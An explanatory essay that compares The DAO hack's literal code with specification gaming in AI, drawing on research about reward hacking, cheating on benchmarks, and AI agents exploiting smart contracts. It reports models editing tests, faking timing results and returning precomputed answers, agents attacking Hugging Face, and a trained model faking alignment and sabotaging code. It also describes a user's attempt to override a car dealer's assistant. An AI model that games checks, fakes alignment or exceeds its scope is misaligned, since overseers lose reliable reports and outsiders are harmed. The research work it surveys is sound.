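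The programmers of a smart contract choose results only for the cases they think of. The program still produces a result for every call, which can make the contract look complete. The results they didn't choose follow from the order of the instructions, as the repeated payments from The DAO did.

Under the theory, the owner of an asset usually decides anything the contract doesn't cover, a right economists call residual control. If a lease for a machine doesn't mention modifications, for example, the owner decides whether to allow them. The DAO's terms gave nobody this right, so in July 2016 the decision was left to the people who wrote and ran Ethereum's software. Arbitrum's users, by contrast, elected a Security Council in advance to make such decisions.

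Giving someone the power to correct a contract's code brings its own risk. *Ethereum's Not-so-Smart Contracts*, a post about The DAO, points out that people with this power can also conspire to steal the money the contract holds. Investors have to accept either mistakes that nobody can correct or a corrector who may be dishonest. Better proofs that the code is correct make uncorrectable mistakes less of a danger, which weakens the case for giving anyone the power to change it.

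### How people judge the letter and the purpose

Hart and Fuller relied on their own sense of what people would say about cars and trucks. Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020) asked volunteers about such rules in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*. In one experiment, 200 volunteers read four short stories, each about a different rule, and said whether someone had broken it. The rules banned shoes in a house, vehicles in a park, sleeping at a station and mobile phones in class. The researchers varied whether the person broke the rule's text, its purpose, both or neither. The table illustrates these four combinations with the ban on shoes, which the owner had introduced to keep the floor clean. The percentages are estimates across all four rules.

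| Example | Text | Purpose | Judged a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty boots | Broken | Broken | 93% |
| Brand-new shoes | Broken | Kept | 62% |
| Muddy bare feet | Kept | Broken | 22% |
| Clean bare feet | Kept | Kept | 4% |

Like the guest with muddy feet, the attacker followed the code but defeated its purpose. Only about a fifth of answers called that kind of act a violation, which gives some support to the view that the attacker broke no rule. But the researchers did not ask whether the act was wrong, or whether someone who profited from it could keep the money. Even if the guest broke no rule, he may still owe the owner an apology and have to clean the floor.

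The sample was also unusual, because the researchers recruited volunteers through social media and about half had some legal training. The pattern was similar among the legally trained volunteers alone. The researchers also warn that they did not make the two kinds of violation equally serious, so breaking the text may have counted for more partly because those violations were more serious.

Another of their experiments suggests that people may be less literal when nobody has prompted them to separate a rule's words from its purpose. The first experiment had made people think about text and purpose while they judged the rule. In this one, 175 volunteers read borderline cases, and each person answered only one kind of question: whether someone had broken the rule, had broken its text or deserved blame. Across 24 cases, judgements that someone had broken the rule followed blame about as closely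 as they followed the text (correlations of 0.61 and 0.55, where 1 is a perfect match).

A larger project, *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen and colleagues, 2022), included 5,794 people and a survey in 15 countries. Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023) describes one of its stories, about a law that punishes any driver whose breath contains a trace of alcohol. The law's purpose is to prevent accidents, so a driver who has used mouthwash breaks only its text, while one who has taken ecstasy breaks only its purpose. People generally gave more weight to the text, and legal experts did so more than others, though the difference in weight varied a lot between countries. In a separate game, pairs of players who could not communicate became more literal when they had an incentive to give the same answer, presumably because each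 could guess how the other would read the words.

This helps explain why literal code appeals to strangers on a network, but it works only if they can read it. Anyone can understand a breath-alcohol limit, whereas most of The DAO's investors could not have understood the split function. If they had tried to guess one another's reading of it, they would surely have agreed on the plain description, that a person leaves with their own share.

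### The case for literal rules

Literal rules let people know in advance what they may do, without guessing what an official will later think the rule was for. Struchiner and colleagues summarise several arguments for literal rules from earlier work by Schauer and others. Literal decisions are quicker and cheaper, and they may also be better on average, because judges who look for the ideal outcome in every case will often get it wrong. People who disagree about morality can still agree on a text and plan around it. The legal theorists Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin argue that even angels would need definite rules, since good intentions would not tell them what was best.

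Applying a law by its purpose can also make treatment less equal. Ori Katz, a researcher at Bar-Ilan University, found in two studies with 300 members of the public and 339 legal practitioners that sympathy for one side affected how people applied a law. The effect was smaller when he told them to follow the law's plain meaning than when he told them to consider the legislature's intention or good policy. Sympathy may well have mattered in Ethereum too, where the community rescued The DAO's investors but not people who had lost smaller sums.

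Literal rules also limit what powerful people can do. Buterin wrote in his 2016 post that smart contracts should give guarantees that hold even if users have no reason to trust the developers. A newcomer with no reputation or expensive licence could then compete with established firms. If well-known people can step in whenever a result looks wrong, users have to trust those people instead. On the day of the attack, Sirer asked how smart contracts would be better than paper ones if somebody could reverse them.

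These benefits outweigh an occasional bad result when people can understand the rule beforehand and no single loss is too great. An exchange's rule that filled orders are final usually meets both conditions. Traders know the rule and may spend the proceeds of one sale on the next purchase, and a trader who loses by it once may gain by it later. Applying a rule literally can also be worth a large loss if everyone available to judge its purpose is corrupt or has a stake in the answer.

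The case for applying the code literally was weak for The DAO's split function, because the loss was enormous and nobody had planned in good faith around the repeated payments. It was stronger for the voting rules, which the website explained in English.

### What judging by purpose requires

People who give up literal rules need some protection against whoever interprets the purpose, so they need an interpreter both sides would have accepted before they knew who would lose. A judge with no money in the fund might qualify, unlike developers with ties to The DAO.

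The interpreter should also publish reasons. In *Quoine*, the Singapore judges disagreed, but each side set out a test, so a programmer who reads the decision can predict how a court might treat the next mispriced trade. Carbonvote produced only totals of ether for and against the fork. When the owners of the Parity wallets asked for help in 2018, nobody could tell from those totals whether voters had supported the fork because of the theft, the size of the loss or the trapped ether, or whether the same reasoning applied to the Parity wallets.

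Finally, someone else has to be able to correct the interpreter. This is possible only if the assets stay in place in the meantime, as they did on Arbitrum but not after the 2016 fork.

Judging a contract by its purpose takes time and money. Owners of $71 million in frozen ether can pay lawyers to argue for weeks, but someone who loses ten ether to a faulty contract usually cannot. For small sums, the code's result will often stand because a better judgement would cost more than the money at stake.

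## Specification gaming by AI systems

AI developers also use literal rules so that people don't have to judge every case. Training or testing a system can produce far more attempts at a task than people could read, so developers often write a program to score the attempts, and that program can reward only what its code checks.

Specification gaming means meeting the literal objective set for an AI system while defeating its purpose. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) applies the term to actions that score highly on an evaluation but are not what the developers or users intended. Researchers call it reward hacking in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system tries many actions and those that earn a high score become more likely. In a well-known early case, a system playing a boat-racing game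 circled to collect bonus items instead of following the course.

### A score that rises while the result gets worse

Suppose a developer wants a program that works out the postage for any parcel. The training process keeps whichever version gives the right price for the most parcels in a sample of ten. It produces three versions in turn:

| Version | How it works | Sample parcels priced correctly | Other parcels priced correctly |
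|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses weight but ignores size | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| 2 | Uses weight and size, with an error for tubes | 9 of 10 | 92% |
| 3 | Stores the ten sample answers and gives zero for anything else | 10 of 10 | 0% |

The process compares only scores, so it keeps version 3, which has the best score but is useless to customers. The developer could detect the problem by testing version 3 on a second, hidden sample, but if training then selected for that sample too, a later version might store those answers as well.

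The score was a good guide at first, since version 2 really was better than version 1. A developer who checked the program by hand at that stage would have had good reason to trust the score. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes the same pattern in reinforcement learning, where the result people want can improve for a while and then suddenly collapse as the score keeps rising.

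### When a score can be gamed

Skalse and colleagues also gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They distinguish the proxy reward, which is the score the developers use, from the true reward, which measures what they want. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and J is the total reward that a policy can expect to earn. The two rewards are "hackable" if there are two policies, A and B, for which

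J_proxy(A) < J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) > J_true(B)

In other words, switching from A to B would raise the score and make the true result worse.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" (Skalse et al., 2022) gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the score counts only the attic. This score is hackable because cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. A score that counts both the attic and the bedroom is safe because it ignores only one room. Any plan that scores higher cleans at least one more of the counted rooms, which makes up for a dirty kitchen.

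Whether a score is safe also depends on how much the owner values each room. If the attic is worth 1 to her, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a score of 1 for every room is still safe. If the kitchen is worth 3, that scoring is unsafe, because the attic and bedroom together score higher than the kitchen (2 against 1) but are worth less to her (2.5 against 3).

The main theorem shows that safe simplifications like these disappear if the robot can act at random. For example, the earlier score counted only the attic and the bedroom, although each of the three rooms is worth 1 to the owner. One robot always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic. Another cleans only the attic. The second robot scores higher, but the first is worth more to the owner, at 1.5 on average compared with 1.

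| Policy | Expected score | Expected value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen always, attic half the time | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Attic only | 1 | 1 |

The second robot scores higher but does less of what the owner wants, so the score is hackable. More generally, the theorem shows that if a system can use any policy, including random ones, a score is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either the score or the true reward gives every policy the same value.

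This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the system takes each action in each situation. If two rewards rank policies differently, and the system can change these frequencies slightly in any direction, some small change will raise one total and lower the other. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't help, because the system can still make small changes among those. A second, more encouraging theorem shows that for a finite list of policies, at least two of which behave differently, there is always some safe score that is simpler or finer than the true reward without being useless.

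Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", since the theorem proves that a harmful change exists, not that training will find it. The definition also covers harmless cases. A score for washing dishes is hackable partly because it gives no credit for solving climate change, which a dishwashing robot will not learn to do. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement for an unhackable score "clearly too restrictive". It argues that a definition should also establish which scores were reasonable proxies to begin with, and how low the true result has to fall to count as hacking.

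Still, the theorem shows that developers cannot write a narrow score for one task and be certain that raising it will never work against anything else they care about. Since nobody can write down everything they want, some room for gaming will nearly always remain. Researchers have to run experiments to find out how often systems exploit it.

### The comparison with The DAO

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, lists The DAO hack as an incident. Its entry reproduces June 2016 posts by Hacking Distributed and Daian. The fund contained no AI, but the event has much in common with specification gaming.

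| | The DAO | A trained AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Literal rule | The split function | The scoring program |
| Purpose | Each token should pay out once | The system should do the task as its designers meant |
| Search for a gap | A person studied public code | Training tries many behaviours and strengthens those that score well |
| Party harmed | The investors | Developers and users, and sometimes outsiders |

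In both the DAO hack and specification gaming by AI systems, people may have stated the intended purpose in text that did not affect the result. The DAO's programmers described it in a code comment, which no node executed, and AI developers often put it in written instructions that the scoring program does not check.

Harm from specification gaming is usually easier to repair in AI training. Developers who discover a flawed scoring rule can correct it and train the system again, whereas The DAO's investors needed a hard fork to recover their money. AI training also has no real counterpart to the claim that The DAO's code entitled the attacker to the funds, because developers do not think a system that cheats on a test has earned its score.

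The DAO hack differs from specification gaming most clearly in where the behaviour came from. The DAO attacker was an outsider with their own aims, who probably knew that the programmers had not meant to allow repeated payments. Correcting the split function would have removed the opportunity without changing what the attacker wanted. A trained system need not start with any wish to cheat. If cheating earns a high score during training, training on that score teaches the system to cheat, and it may then do so in other tasks.

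Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings in which a model could score highly by doing something unintended, such as inventing a summary of a missing article or recording an invalid sale to reach a quota. They then compared four pairs of language models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first further training that included reinforcement learning. The second model gamed the score more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. The increase averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the training had used coding tasks. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some of the earlier models struggled to get far enough in a task to cheat.

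### Whether the models know

Unlike the boat-racing system, which had no information about the purpose of a race, language models can describe what their users want. In that respect, they are more like the DAO attacker.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated after several models cheated on its programming and research tasks. Its report, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), focuses on o3, which OpenAI released that April. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program instead returned the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and interfered with the timing so that it appeared to take almost no time.

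METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks. On a smaller set of research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests this may be because o3 could read the whole scoring program in the smaller set. Like the DAO attacker, it could examine the exact rule and look for gaps. The true rates may be higher. METR found the cases by checking suspiciously high scores and having another model review the records, and each method missed cases the other caught.

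After o3 had planned the trick with the graphics chip, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions had matched what the user wanted. Its written reasoning on METR's tasks did contain plans to cheat, but the ten answers show only that o3 could recognise the conflict when asked, not that it had considered the user's wishes before acting.

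Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR tested versions of one task that told the model to solve it in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward-hack. It ran each version 20 times, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts, though METR concedes that the model could probably tell the situation was contrived. People who did METR's tasks could earn more by scoring well, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way, though people also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

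### Tests that nobody can pass honestly

It is often hard to tell a clever solution from a cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by giving models programming tasks with tests that contradict the written instructions. In one task, the instructions call for a function that returns 2 for a certain input, but the altered test requires 3. The researchers told the models that the instructions took priority and prohibited them from changing the tests. A model could therefore pass only by breaking the instructions.

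This reverses The DAO's terms, which gave the code priority over the English. Many models followed the code anyway. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, passed 76% of the impossible tasks in a set based on repairs to real software. In another version of the set, where two tests contradicted each other, it passed 54%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. On short, self-contained problems with one altered test, GPT-5 passed 2.9%. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected a test and returned the answer needed to pass, or that made any comparison with the expected answer return equal.

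The wording of the instructions greatly affected cheating on the short problems. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of those with contradictory tests when told to follow the specification and pass all the tests, but on only 1% when told to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. The same change reduced o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. The figures for the looser wording exaggerate the models' disregard for instructions, because nobody could both follow the specification and pass all the tests. But GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the software repairs even with the strict wording, so unclear instructions can't explain all the cheating.

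Cheating also fell when Zhong and colleagues let the models end a task by flagging it for human review. GPT-5's rate on the contradictory software repairs dropped from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though the option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. METR's reminders may have done so little because they told o3 not to cheat without offering it another way to finish.

### How to count a cheat

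By 2026, cheating had become common enough to make some measurements unusable. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts:

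| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR wanted to know how well the model could do the work, but the figure of over 270 hours mostly reflects its ability to defeat the tests. Someone who believed that whatever the scoring program accepts is a success would still have to choose that figure. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which may underestimate a model's ability, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly.

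In 2016, Hacking Distributed accused The DAO's developers of a similar one-sidedness. It argued that they would happily have kept the attacker's money if he had lost it by mistake, so they could not consistently complain when he won. Evaluators who remove undeserved passes should likewise be careful not to add undeserved failures. Excluding cheating attempts is a fairer compromise in principle, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

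METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other test results and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR reports that this did not change its conclusions.)

In July 2026, specification gaming harmed an outside company. OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out sequences of actions on their own, on hacking tasks in what was meant to be an isolated environment. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents working on them looked for a general way to get a passing score. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal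 the answers. METR had to rely on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, for much of its analysis, so the details are less certain than the main finding.

### AI agents that search contracts for flaws

AI agents can also search a smart contract for payments its programmers did not intend, as the DAO attacker did. When a researcher asks an agent to do this in a simulation, finding the flaw is the task, so success is not specification gaming.

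In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published a study from a research programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They tested ten models on simulated copies of 405 contracts that people had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Together, the models exploited 207 of the contracts and took a simulated $550.1 million. The models' training data may have included accounts of many of these thefts, so the results on contracts exploited after that data ended are more informative. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model, exploited 13 of 20 such contracts and took a simulated $3.7 million.

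The researchers also tried two models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each found two new ones, worth $3,694 in total. Running one of the models, GPT-5, on all the contracts cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218. The flaws were real. An anonymous white-hat hacker recovered the money from the first contract and returned it to its owners before the researchers could arrange a rescue. Four days after the agents found the second flaw, someone else used it to take about $1,000.

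Xiao and colleagues calculate that the value of simulated thefts from recent contracts doubled every 1.3 months over the year. That trend depends heavily on two contracts, which account for 92% of the value. The success rate, which is less sensitive to a few large thefts, rose from 2% to about 56% on the same contracts.

Later tests give a more mixed picture. In February 2026, OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec released EVMbench, a benchmark of 120 flaws that human auditors had found in 40 projects. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) reports that the best agent in the original test detected 45.6% of the flaws and exploited 72.2% of a selected subset. Peng and colleagues then tested agents on 22 real thefts that happened after the release of every model they used. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws, but when five agents each tried to exploit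 all 22 contracts, none of the 110 attempts succeeded.

The failed attempts are hard to reconcile with the Anthropic study, which also used real thefts that happened after the models were trained, but the tests differed in difficulty. Xiao and colleagues gave each agent a million units of simulated currency and counted a contract as exploited if one of eight attempts worked. Peng and colleagues required the agents to do more of the preparation themselves. One member of Peng's team works for BlockSec, a blockchain security firm that has an interest in showing that companies still need human experts, but the team's scripts and data are public, so others can check the result.

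Agents can also game tests of their ability to exploit contracts. For *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, researchers at the investment firm a16z crypto asked an agent running GPT-5.4 to exploit 20 contracts that had suffered real attacks. It succeeded on 10, but it had been looking up the original attacks on the public ledger and using them as a guide, so its score overstated the skill the researchers wanted to measure. According to MPost's *When AI Agent Finds The Bug But Can’t Break The System*, the agent succeeded on only 2 of the 20 once the researchers blocked access to this information. Adding guidance on types of attack raised the success rate to 70%, but this is less impressive than it looks because the researchers had based the guidance on the same 20 cases.

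*CyberChainBench* (June 2026) covers 541 real incidents on nine blockchains and scores AI agents on finding, exploiting and repairing flaws.

What criminals have done with AI is less certain. Bloomberg's *AI-hacking threat pushes $130 billion crypto sector to the brink* reports that two thefts in April 2026 took almost $600 million and that investigators at TRM Labs think the hackers probably used AI. They infer this from how sophisticated the attacks were, which is not proof. One of the two was probably the Kelp theft, in which the attackers broke into servers, so even if they used AI, it did not necessarily find a flaw in a contract.

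Defenders have had at least one clear success. On 29 May 2026, a day after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, the security researcher Taylor Hornby used it to find a flaw in Zcash, a cryptocurrency that can hide payment details. The flaw, which was in the currency's own software rather than in a smart contract, had been there for more than four years and would have let an attacker create unlimited coins. According to Bloomberg's *Crypto Token’s 50% Wipeout Shows Magnitude of AI-Hacking Threat*, the developers fixed it and think it unlikely that anyone had used it, but the price fell by about half after they disclosed it.

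An agent of this kind would probably have caught The DAO's flaw. Peng and colleagues list reentrancy among the well-known patterns that agents reliably detect, and the average run in the Anthropic study cost $1.22. A warning would have been most useful before the sale, because attackers could have run the same search on the published code and acted without waiting for a vote.

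## Training models on intent rather than exact rules

An agent that can find a flaw like The DAO's may also be able to exploit it. Better scoring programs would only partly prevent this, since almost any score leaves something out. Developers have therefore also tried to train models to consider what people want from a rule as well as its wording.

### Contracts with gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compared the reward that developers set for an AI system to a contract. It argued that rewards are incomplete for much the same reasons economists give for incomplete contracts, and called misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

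One of their examples is a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. It learned the job in an empty room, but now a vase stands in its path. The reward depends only on boxes, so the robot knocks the vase over. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, even if her contract didn't mention vases. Law and custom add implied terms to her contract, and if she broke the vase, she might lose her job, feel ashamed or have to pay for it.

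Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought that AI systems would need the same outside help. They wanted a system to predict which actions a community would condemn and count that against those actions, much as people do when they feel guilty. They did not want developers to program in a list of norms, because the right answer varies too much. For example, the boxes might contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, or the patients might consider the vase sacred.

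The claim that the code was the whole contract leaves out implied terms. If the code were the whole contract, the attacker would have been allowed to call the split function repeatedly because the code didn't forbid it. But the investors lived in societies that already had rules about taking other people's money. The DAO's terms did exclude some outside sources, which a defender of the attacker could cite, but the paragraph on the website excluded the fund's own descriptions in English, not the law or ordinary morality.

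The proposal is weaker where a community disagrees. Ethereum's users split over the fork, so a system that had to predict their verdict would have had no single answer. A system trained this way would also learn its community's prejudices.

### How a model learns a purpose that nobody coded

The 2018 paper left the technical problem open, and language models have since gone some way towards solving it. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. Much of this writing discusses the purposes behind rules and promises, including court judgments and complaints about people who kept the letter of a promise but broke its spirit. To predict such text well, a model has to pick up what people usually want from promises and rules, even when nobody has written those expectations as explicit terms.

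Developers then have people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, and they train a second model to predict those choices. They use its predictions as the score for further training. This can catch problems that a scoring program misses. In the earlier postage example, anyone who read version 3 would have noticed that it had merely stored the ten sample answers. But a person who saw only its results on the sample would have preferred it too.

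Some developers also state their aims in a document and train their models on it. Anthropic published its first "constitution" for Claude in May 2023. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026), Claude struggled to apply the company's guidelines to new situations, and Anthropic released a replacement in January 2026. Azar reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) that the company uses the new text to produce synthetic (model-generated) training data and to rank responses.

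### Rules and judgement in two published documents

Anthropic wrote *Claude’s Constitution* mainly for the model to read. The document accepts much of the case for literal rules, which also make violations easier to spot and manipulation harder. But Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate judgement, and it tries to explain the rules it does impose.

Part of its reasoning is that training on a narrow rule can have broad effects. Suppose developers train Claude to always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when this doesn't help the person. Claude might learn that it is the kind of system that protects itself first, and then behave that way elsewhere.

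Claude is supposed to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". If a user asks it to edit some code "so the tests don't fail" and it can't find a proper solution, it should tell the user rather than write code that recognises the tests, which is one of the tricks Zhong and colleagues found models using on their impossible tasks. If the constitution is unclear or contradictory, Claude should follow its spirit.

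Anthropic keeps a few rules fixed and calls them "hard constraints". One forbids serious help with a bioweapons attack, however persuasive the argument for helping. In the constitution, Anthropic also tells Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even when Claude is confident that doing so would be right. Anthropic's reason is that training might give Claude bad values without anyone noticing, including Claude.

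OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) relies more on ranks. It sorts instructions into five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. A higher level overrides a lower one, and nobody can override the root rules in a conversation. Most root rules are prohibitions, such as those on contributing to catastrophic risks, causing direct physical harm or violating laws. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing.

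One of the root rules, "Respect the letter and spirit of instructions", is itself a fixed rule against reading instructions too literally. The model should consider the context, the underlying intent and the plausible preferences of everyone affected, including third parties. But it must not pursue goals that its instructions neither state nor logically require. For instance, it may advise a user on a difficult colleague, but must never message the colleague on its own initiative.

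OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company doesn't simply tell a capable model to "be helpful and safe". Intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs to make, and if the model set all the limits, people couldn't debate where they should be. This is a good argument for writing purposes down even when a model can guess them. The DAO's investors would have had less to argue about if someone had asked them beforehand whether a last-minute vote was fair.

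### An agent that finds the flaw

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to manage its investments, which include 100 tokens in the fund from the first worked example. The fund has The DAO's split function. A manager tells the agent to leave the fund and get out as much ether as possible. The agent finds in the code that an ordinary split would bring 100 ether, while twenty nested calls would bring 2,000. Under a literal reading of the instruction, the agent should make the nested calls.

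Under the Model Spec, the agent should work out what the manager meant, which was presumably the company's own share. It must also stay within an agreed scope of goals, costs and side effects that the user has accepted. Hacking and acquiring resources are outside that scope unless the instructions explicitly authorise them. The agent should therefore withdraw 100 ether and report the flaw.

Anthropic's constitution reaches the same result in a different way. It asks Claude to serve its clients' deeper aims while still caring about other people, like a contractor who won't break the safety codes that protect the neighbours. It also holds Claude to a higher standard for actions nobody requested, comparing them to a financial adviser moving a client's money into bad investments without being asked.

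If the manager hears about the flaw and orders the agent to use it, the two documents may give different reasons for refusing. The constitution asks Claude to weigh the harm, which here would be large, hard to reverse, caused directly by Claude, and imposed on investors who haven't consented. Claude should refuse openly rather than pretend to try and fail. Under the Model Spec, the order could count as explicit authorisation, so a refusal would have to rest on a root rule, most obviously the one against violating laws. A model would probably treat the exploit as theft, but after the two acquittals in New York, a determined manager could dispute that.

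The case is harder if somebody else starts to drain the fund, as happened on 21 June 2016. The agent could use the flaw to move the other investors' ether to safety, as the white hats did. The Model Spec rules this out, because a model must not act as an enforcer of laws or morality and must stay within its scope even if leaving it seems to be in the user's interest. The agent should alert the manager and ask for permission. Anthropic's document is less categorical, but it advises caution about actions that nobody requested, which suggests the same course.

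This restraint could lead to losses. The white hats' rescue worked because they acted quickly and without a vote, and an agent that waited for a reply might have been too late. The restriction still seems sensible because a mistaken rescue looks like a theft to the people whose money is moved, and many copies of the same model could make the same mistake at once.

### Understanding a purpose and acting on it

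Both companies say that their models do not always behave as the documents describe. OpenAI gives several reasons in its 2026 post. Training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach something inconsistent with it, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

Training still depends on scores, whether they come from a program that runs tests, a model that predicts human preferences, or a model that compares an answer with a written document. This is the underlying difficulty, because training reinforces whatever scores well, including answers that the grader approves by mistake. A grader that considers the purpose of a task is much harder to fool than a list of ten postage prices, but it is still a literal specification in the relevant sense, because the model is trained to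 get the grader's approval.

A model can therefore understand an intention and act against it, as o3 did in METR's tests.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield took a possible remedy from economics. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they spend more time on test practice and less on teaching that is harder to measure, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, if developers can't reliably reward the parts of a task that are hard to measure, they may do better to reduce the reward for the measurable part, or even remove it. Rewarding a coding model less for passing tests would reduce the incentive to cheat on them, but the model might also take longer to learn to program.

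Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) examined how cheating in training affects the rest of a model's behaviour. Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour in many situations after training on something much narrower. The researchers took a model trained only to predict text, gave it information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training where such cheats worked.

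The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also did things that nobody had rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims while reasoning about harmful goals of its own, cooperated with malicious people, and tried to sabotage code, including the code for the study. After the researchers gave it standard safety training based on ordinary conversations, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

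One of the remedies that worked, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour did not follow. The likely explanation is that a model learns something about what kind of agent it is from the acts that training rewards. If it believes that cheating is forbidden, a reward for cheating also teaches it to be an agent that breaks rules and deceives people, whereas if cheating is allowed, it is only a way of doing the task.

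People draw the same distinction about smart contracts. A future employer would have no reason to worry about a programmer who drained a contract in a contest that invited strangers to try, but would have reason to worry about one who used the same code to drain an investment fund.

The study shows that this kind of spread can happen but doesn't measure how often it does, since the researchers supplied the cheats and selected tasks on which the cheats worked. Inoculation also doesn't stop the cheating itself. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment, which then appears only when something in the context triggers it. A developer who tests such a model in ordinary conversations could miss the problem, as reviewers did when they tried The DAO's split function with ordinary investors in mind.

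In March 2026, OpenAI published its own tests of how well models follow the Model Spec, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). The tests are meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. OpenAI thinks the results show real improvement over time, with a small part of the effect due to judging older models by newer policies. The tests are useful for finding places where a model has misunderstood the text. They are less informative about a model that understands the text, as o3 understood its user, but cheats when a score depends on it.

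### Interpreting instructions as courts do

OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a written constitution together with case law. A constitution can't cover every case in advance, so a legal system also needs rulings that clarify it. The Spec's worked examples pair an acceptable and an unacceptable answer to the same request, and they help clarify the Spec somewhat as precedents do.

Several of its other rules have close parallels in law. A higher authority prevails over a lower one, and a later instruction usually replaces an earlier one of the same rank, as with statutes. If a user seems to have left out the word "not", the model should suspect a mistake and check before doing anything with serious consequences. Courts likewise correct some obvious mistakes in contracts, but no Ethereum node could have corrected the mistake in the split function.

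Legal scholars have begun to read these documents as lawyers read a statute. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* says that Anthropic's text includes concrete tools for interpretation, such as definitions, examples and a distinction between strong and weak duties. It also says that the text generally puts Anthropic's interests above those of users and operators, the businesses that build on Claude. That claim is disputable, because the constitution tells Claude to be quite cautious about exposing the company to legal or reputational harm but also says that Claude shouldn't otherwise favour Anthropic's interests when deciding how to help people. Careful readers can evidently disagree about what the document means, much as they did about "The DAO Creation".

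In court, an independent judge would resolve such a disagreement. A model that interprets its own instructions is in a weaker position because it works for one side, so the other investors in the fund never agreed to it as an interpreter. Its reasons may not be public either, since OpenAI says it hides some models' reasoning from users, except perhaps in summary. There is more room for correction, because under the Model Spec models should prefer reversible actions and ask first when a misunderstanding would have serious consequences, which leaves a person time to disagree. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raised the possibility that robots would need specialised legal institutions to resolve ambiguity for them, but left it for later work.

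### The loss of predictability

The split function would have given the same result to anyone who called it in the same way, and a careful reader of the code could have worked out that result beforehand. Nobody can work out beforehand how a model will interpret a purpose. A small change of wording or retraining may change the answer.

People can also argue with a model. An attacker who wants a payment from a smart contract has to find a sequence of calls that the code accepts, but an attacker dealing with an agent can claim to be a lawyer, invent an emergency or argue that the fund's purpose requires the payment. OpenAI's document tells the model not to let users' messages change how it interprets higher-ranking rules. In one example, a user orders a car dealer's assistant to ignore its instructions and sell him a car for $1, and the assistant should refuse. The rule is sensible, but the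 model has to recognise each new attempt, whereas a contract with a minimum price rejects any offer below it.

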